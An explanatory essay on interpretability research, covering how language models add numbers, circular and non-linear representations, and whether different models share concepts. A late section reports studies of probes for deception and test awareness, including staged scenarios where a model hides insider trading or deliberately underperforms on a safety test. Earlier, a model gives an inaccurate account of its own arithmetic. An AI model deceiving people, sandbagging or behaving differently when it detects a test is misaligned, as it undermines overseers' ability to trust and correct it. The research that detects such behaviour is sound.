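For 36 + 59, the answer 95 scores 4, 96 scores about 1.12 and 85 scores about 3.81. Each circle contributes to these scores. Without the circle with two steps, which is rule 3, the lead of 95 over 96 shrinks from 2.88 to 0.88. Small networks trained to add remainders are a similar case. Researchers had described two rival methods in these networks, the "clock" and the "pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that, despite their low-level differences, both approximately follow the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders.

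Researchers still disagree about whether the model has one organised procedure. Nikankin and colleagues think it has an unordered collection of rules, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark think it builds a helix for the sum and then reads the answer from it. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two angles, and they accept that this method may be one of several in the same model. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue more generally that compact mechanisms coexist with cruder heuristics.

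### Rough size and last digit

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a mixture of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of units that are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced how these units affect each other. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

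This method works without a carry but needs a good estimate. If the first path had estimated 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, so we would expect some errors of exactly ten. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 and carried the 1, which is the method people learn at school but not the one the researchers had traced.

An intervention provides evidence for the last-digit path. The unit for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active when the model predicts the year of a journal article from its volume number. Replacing it with the unit for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. However, Lindsey and colleagues say that the tracing method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

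### Whether the total is a variable

Even if such a model has only many partial rules and no explicit variable for the sum, the total of the rules' votes could be considered a variable spread over many neurons. If the votes go straight into the scores for the possible answers, this is true but trivial, because the total is just the model's output. The idea is more interesting if the votes build up a state that later layers use, as they do with the board in Othello-GPT.

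Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found such a state in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked questions such as "What is six months after August?" The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. They used DAS, the search method described earlier, to find the directions that carry the result, separately for each kind of question. They then copied the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". On questions about months, this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly.

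Copying in the other direction made the model answer a sum with the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never with a month. Two questions with the same answer, September, but different sums, 9 and 21, led to different numbers, so the copied state held more than the name of the answer. The researchers hadn't trained the directions on these transfers between tasks, which makes it less likely that the search created the effect. This state meets Yetman's conditions for representing the sum.

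Many neurons together produce this variable. Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, which form groups that match the circles. Within a group, each neuron pushes the state in its own direction, and the combined push points to the right place on the circle. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer's feedforward network reduced it only to 86%.

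Removing one rule can't show whether the model stores a total, because both accounts predict the same loss of certainty in the answer. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons that track odd and even, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, much as it would in the invented example. Copying the total into a different task is a better test, since separate votes for "14" would not lead the model to answer "February".

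The evidence comes from one model, and the steering evidence is weaker than the rest. To steer the answer by moving the state around the circles, the researchers had to make the circles about ten times their natural size. For this reason, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* calls the story compelling but incomplete. It is an account of the same work by Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers are based.

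### Whether the carry has a state of its own

A model that adds angles, or combines a rough size with a last digit, doesn't need a carry, just as a fielder can catch a ball without working out where it will land. Searching such a model for a carry would likely find nothing. But some models write a number one digit at a time from the left. To get the first digit of 147 + 255 right, such a model has to account for whether the columns to the right will produce a carry.

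Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that these models look only one column ahead. If the tens digits add up to 10 or more, there will be a carry into the hundreds, and if they add up to 8 or less, there won't. If they add up to 9, as 4 and 5 do here, the carry depends on the units, so the model has to guess. As this predicts, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B made most of their first-digit mistakes in these cases. Accuracy also fell when there were more numbers to add, which the rule predicts because larger carries make more cases uncertain.

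Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to Gemma's 97.1%. But their calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, 10 of the 100 possible pairs add up to 9, so guessing in those cases would give about 95% accuracy overall. Gemma therefore seems to get some information from the units after all.

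Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, explain such errors differently. They studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers, and propose that it estimates a continuous "carry potential" and then rounds it down. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9 and the units digits to 12, so the potential is

9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02

Rounding down gives a carry of 1, but a small error in the estimate would give 0, and the model would write 3 instead of 4. In the final layer, the activations changed smoothly with this potential, and errors clustered near the points where the carry changes.

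This is evidence against the claim that a carry never has a state of its own. Reading the carry from the final layer would prove little, because the carry can be computed from the digit the model is about to write and the sum of the digits in that column. The continuous potential can't be computed from those two numbers. Whether the model uses the potential is a separate question. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) also leaves that question open for its probes of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as does *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) for its probes of carries in written-out column addition.

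The two explanations predict different errors. In 140 + 250, the tens digits add to 9 but the potential is only 0.90. In 149 + 149, they add to 8 but the potential is 0.98. A model that looks one column ahead should make more errors on the first sum, while a model that rounds a noisy estimate should make more on the second. The studies used different models, so both explanations could be right.

Longer numbers also test whether a model has a general carrying procedure, which should work even when a carry passes through several columns. A model that looks only one column ahead should fail on such sums. Llama-3-8B writes six-digit answers as two three-digit tokens. Its accuracy on the last digit of the first token fell sharply when the carry into that digit had started two columns away, but not when it had started in the next column. The model therefore seems to use a short-range rule, even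 though each token covers three digits.

Experiments that exclude carries can't settle the matter. In *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025), replacing one group of neurons in Llama-3-8B often changed only the units digit of the answer, and other groups did the same for the tens and hundreds. But the main tests used only sums without carries.

A more direct test would be to copy a suspected carry between sums of very different sizes. For example, a researcher could copy the suspected state from 17 + 25, which has a carry, into 36 + 51, which has none. If the answer changes from 87 to 97, the state probably represents a carry. If it changes to 37 or 47, the researcher has probably copied the rough size of the first sum instead.

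## Representations that are present but hard to find

A model can represent a feature in a state that researchers fail to find. Relabelling the discs as "mine" and "theirs" was enough to make Othello-GPT's board readable, but a state can also have a shape that the usual tools aren't designed to detect, or represent something that nobody has a word for or can label reliably.

### The linear representation hypothesis

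Most tools for reading activations rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activations. In the version that Sharkey and colleagues describe, the network combines concepts by adding their vectors, and the length of each vector indicates how strongly the concept applies. If "French" is the direction (1, 0) and "polite" is (0, 1), a slightly French and very polite text might produce the activation vector (1, 3). A linear probe can then read either concept without interference from the other.

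A network can use more directions than it has dimensions, as long as few concepts are active at once. For example, three concepts can be represented by directions 120° apart in a plane. If only one concept is active, with strength 1, the state's projection is 1 onto that concept's direction and −0.5 onto the other two, so the active concept can be identified. If all three are equally active, they cancel out and the state is zero. Sparse autoencoders are popular because they can search for these directions without labels.

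The success of linear probes is good evidence for the weak version of the hypothesis, that networks represent some concepts in this way. The strong version, that they represent every concept in this way, is false for at least some networks.

### Days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for concepts that take more than one dimension to represent. They trained sparse autoencoders, grouped similar directions and examined the shape each group formed. In both models, the days of the week and the months of the year each lay in order around a circle.

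If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, an ideal circle puts day k at

(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

Here is what the best possible linear probe would read from this circle if a researcher trained it on the numbers 0 to 6:

| Day | Number | Position on the circle | Probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | 2.0 |
| Tuesday | 1 | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.8 |
| Wednesday | 2 | (−0.22, 0.97) | 1.2 |
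| Thursday | 3 | (−0.90, 0.43) | 3.0 |
| Friday | 4 | (−0.90, −0.43) | 4.8 |
| Saturday | 5 | (−0.22, −0.97) | 5.2 |
| Sunday | 6 | (0.62, −0.78) | 4.0 |

The probe puts Monday after Wednesday, and its R² is only 0.66, although each day's position on the circle identifies it perfectly. A probe with separate outputs for the cosine and the sine would make no errors. Linear tools can therefore still find the circle if the researcher thinks to look for one.

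Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the circular part of the activations to the position of a different day and replaced the rest with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this had almost the same effect as copying in all of the layer's activations from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right.

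A model may represent the months as a circle and still calculate in some other way. Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by adding ordinary numbers, as described earlier. Feucht and colleagues found that the last word held the information needed for the answer just after layer 18, but their probes couldn't reliably find a circle there until layers 22 to 25. Someone who looked only for the circle would have missed that information in the layers between.

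Llama-3.1-8B also represents the time of day, but in a different direction from the one that runs between neighbouring days on the circle. Engels and colleagues had found some evidence that the points between two days represent times of day, since "very early on Tuesday" lay slightly closer to Monday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far. Shifting the model's internal state halfway to the next day changed the hour it predicted for an event by about a minute, while a shift of the same size in a different direction changed it by between one and two hours. A continuous feature, such as colour, might behave differently.

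### Sequences stored by size

A linear method can isolate a circular representation, because a circle lies in a plane. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a code that no linear method can separate into its parts. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them, so the networks had to store the whole sequence in a state of fixed size. The smallest networks used the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred, and encoded its position in the magnitude of the vector. The researchers call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to read the next.

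In a tiny version, the state is a single number. The letter A adds to it and B subtracts from it, by 1 for the first letter, 0.5 for the second and 0.25 for the third:

| Sequence | BBB | BBA | BAB | BAA | ABB | ABA | AAB | AAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | −1.75 | −1.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

If the state is 0.25, it is positive, so the first letter is A. Subtracting A's contribution of 1 leaves −0.75, so the second letter is B. Subtracting B's contribution of −0.5 leaves −0.25, so the third letter is also B. The state contains the entire sequence, but a linear probe for the third letter can only apply a single cut-off, and no cut-off gets more than five of the eight sequences right.

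Networks with 64 numbers in their state repeated 97% of sequences perfectly. The researchers first looked for a separate linear subspace for each position, but swapping the best ones they found almost never produced the expected sequence. They then replaced a symbol by adding the difference between the new and old symbols' vectors, scaled to suit the position, and this produced the expected sequence 87% of the time. Linear probes failed on these networks, and so did small neural networks trained to read the whole sequence at once. The probes that worked read one symbol at a time and used each answer to help read the next. Since such a probe does much of the computation itself, the successful edits are better evidence than the probes that the network stores symbols as these scaled vectors.

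Large language models may not have such a code. Csordás and colleagues found it only in small recurrent networks. Networks with 512 or more numbers in their state had a separate subspace for each position. The code also suits only tasks that need the symbols in a fixed order. But the researchers think large models might develop something similar, because these models also have limited space for a huge number of concepts.

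### A count on a twisting curve

A language model can predict line breaks in fixed-width text only if it keeps track of how many characters the current line contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model's average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve that lies almost entirely within six dimensions. A linear probe still predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, so a probe's high score does not show that the model stores the count along a straight line.

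A curve leaves more room between neighbouring counts than a straight line does. Suppose no vector can be longer than 1. If 150 counts are evenly spaced along a straight line from −1 to 1, neighbours are 0.013 apart. If the counts are instead evenly spaced along a closed curve that circles once in one plane while circling five times in another, with every vector of length 1, neighbours are 0.15 apart, about eleven times as far.

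The curve also helps the model compare the count with the line width. Attention compares two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. If each quantity were a single number, a count of 42 would score 1,890 with a width of 45 and 4,200 with a width of 100, so the score would be higher when the end of the line was further away. With curves, an attention head can rotate one to line up with the other, so the score is highest when the count is just below the width. When the researchers replaced the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for a different count, the model changed its prediction of the line break.

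Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and activation patching, but made little progress. They later realised that they had been probing for quantities other than the ones the model represents cleanly. They made progress with a method similar to a sparse autoencoder, which found ten units that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65.

A weakness of this approach is that it breaks one variable into ten pieces, and someone has to notice that they belong together. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show that a sparse autoencoder can capture a curve with a small group of directions that together contain the whole curve, or with many units that each cover one stretch. A study of the same task in open models, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, reports that automatically generated descriptions of the units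 often miss their role in counting.

### One concept in several pieces

A model might also have several partial states for a feature instead of a single state. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) calls this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the model uses separate mechanisms for the same concept in different contexts, and entangled if changing one concept also affects unrelated ones.

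In their main example, Kumar and colleagues compare two small networks that draw a nearly symmetrical skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel draws a picture. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder bred the first network by repeatedly choosing images they liked. Kumar and colleagues then used ordinary training to make the second network draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical. In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing a single weight can alter the height of the mouth and leave the rest intact. In the trained network, the two sides don't match until the final layer, and changing a weight distorts the picture.

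For a simpler example, suppose two networks both output 4 at x = −2 and x = 2. The first calculates 1 × x². The second calculates −2 × x when x is negative and 2 × x when x is positive. Doubling the weight in the first network changes both outputs to 8, while doubling one of the weights in the second changes only one output. A researcher who found only the second network's rule for positive x could edit it successfully and still miss the rule for negative x, which the network also uses to produce the pattern.

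The evidence that language models have this problem is much weaker. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals, also in all three trials. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model adds different kinds of object with separate mechanisms, but a single mechanism that received a slightly wrong number could make the same mistake. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that help to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, so that model, at least, uses part of the same mechanism for different kinds of addition.

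### When the model's concepts are not ours

The states described so far all stand for something with a familiar name, such as a day or a number of characters, but a model may divide up the world differently. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them. A probe for "fish" might work well on anglers' photographs but badly on photographs of fish in a river, because the model's variable is closer to "fish or fingers".

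A model's version of a concept is sometimes more accurate than the dataset's labels. Sharkey and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder unit that distinguished acceptable from unacceptable sentences better than the official labels did. More often, they report, a sparse autoencoder has no single unit or small set of units for the concept researchers want. The model may not use that concept, or the autoencoder may have failed to capture it. For example, autoencoders trained on general text usually have no good unit for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats do.

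Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for concepts that people and machines don't yet share. They demonstrated this with one new word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes the answers more varied. People already understood both concepts. A concept that only the machine has will probably be harder to learn, because someone has to work out what the new word means.

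Some alignment researchers are more optimistic. They think the world is structured so that any efficient learner, human or artificial, will develop certain concepts, including something close to "tree". They also expect an advanced system to store its knowledge in a uniform format, because planning may require it to combine any fact with any other. Anyone who worked out the format could then read the whole world model without decoding features one at a time.

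Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result that supports the first of these ideas. It concerns two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 30% or 80% of the time, and both agents predict 2,000 tosses. One agent's variable is the coin's bias, which we could infer almost certainly from either half of the tosses. The other agent's variable accounts for everything the two halves have in common, so once we know its value, seeing one half doesn't help us predict the other. That variable must determine the bias, because otherwise the first half would still reveal the bias and so help us predict the second.

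The theorem guarantees that a translation between the two variables exists, but not that it is linear or easy to find. It also allows two similar concepts to both be natural. "Good" and "seems good to people" might both qualify, and they would be hard to tell apart in most examples.

There is also some evidence against a uniform format. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model wrote about the tower as if it were there, but the change did not carry over to what it wrote about Rome. Today's models may not be advanced enough for the argument to apply.

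Researchers dispute whether different models develop the same representations. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that bigger models can look more alike by chance. It finds that much of the apparent convergence disappears after correcting for this, and that what remains is mostly agreement about which items are close together.

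Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the two sides use different standards of similarity. Suppose one model places "cat", "dog" and "car" at 0, 1 and 10 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 3. The models agree about every nearest neighbour but not about the distances. The Platonic hypothesis requires a very strong kind of agreement, but the main evidence for it is about nearest neighbours.

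Training on a wide range of tasks seems to help. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* describes transformers trained on seven geometric tasks about the same 5,075 cities. Different tasks produced differently shaped internal maps, but models trained on several tasks developed similar maps even when they had no tasks in common. This is encouraging for researchers who hope to apply what they learn about one general-purpose model to another. But Landau and Keren point out that similarity between models doesn't show what their states represent, since two image models could agree perfectly while both using "fish or fingers".

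### Features that are hard to label

A supervised probe needs labelled examples, which are easy to produce for an Othello board. It is much harder to label examples by whether a model is deceiving someone or has detected that it is being tested.

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B. Some training examples contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and others came from simple role-playing scenarios. The researchers then tested the probes in more realistic settings, such as one where the model conceals insider trading and one where it deliberately does badly on a safety test. The AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.

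These impressive scores show that the activations differ between the two kinds of response. But the researchers staged the situations, so the probe may partly detect an instruction to lie or a story in which a character would lie. They did not think the probe was robust enough to defend against deception.

Probes for test awareness raise a similar problem. Also in 2025, Jord Nguyen and colleagues reported that linear probes on the same model could distinguish between prompts from real evaluations and prompts that people use in practice. Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues then studied 15 models with 270 million to 70 billion weights and found that the separation was clearer in larger models. The models may represent that they are being tested, or only that the text looks artificial. Comparing the probes with a predictor that uses only the wording would help distinguish these possibilities, as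 it did with probes for truth.

Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that we don't yet have the examples we would need to tell whether a deception detector works. A false statement is deceptive only if the model believes otherwise and is trying to mislead someone. A model that is playing a character, or repeating a phrase it learned in training, may meet neither condition. So to label the examples, we would already need to know a good deal about the model's beliefs and aims, which is what we wanted to learn from the detector. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider several workarounds, which they think are valuable but not enough by themselves.

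Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a more general version of the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with a camera, the video may look normal even though the AI's internal states contain the information that the diamond is gone. We could train a second system, called a reporter, to read those states and answer "Is the diamond still there?"

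People can provide training answers only for cases they understand. A reporter that reads what the AI knows about the diamond would match all those answers, but so would a reporter that works out what a person watching the video would believe. They would differ only when the video is misleading and nobody has noticed, which is when we most need the right answer. Neither more labels of the same kind nor a more accurate probe would help distinguish the two reporters.

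Alex Mallen and colleagues tested a simple version of this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question, then tried to read the right answers from the activations. The best probe closed 89% of the gap in AUC between the contexts where the models answered truthfully and those where they didn't. On questions harder than any in the probe's training, it closed 75%. These results are encouraging because the probes could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one. But the researchers trained the models to make these mistakes deliberately, and a model that learned to mislead people in ordinary training might store the right answer in a less accessible form.

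### Searches that take too long

Even if a researcher has good labels and knows what shape to expect, finding the parts of a network that matter can take impractically long. A network with only 100 neurons contains about 17 trillion different sets of ten. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied typical search problems, such as finding the smallest set of neurons that can produce the network's output on a given input without the others.

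They proved that many problems of this kind are intractable for simple feedforward networks. Under standard assumptions in computer science, this means no method can solve every case in a reasonable time once the networks are large. Many remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough, or if certain features of the network or the circuit are small.

These proofs are about the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to search than the hardest possible networks. Researchers can also test a particular hypothesis quickly by fitting a linear probe or swapping one state between two runs. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham show that some less ambitious searches are tractable too. For example, a researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, and then put the last one back. The resulting set may be far from the smallest that produces the right output, but it stops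 producing that output without the last neuron.

Researchers usually rely on fast approximate searches, so a small circuit for a feature may exist even if a search doesn't find one.
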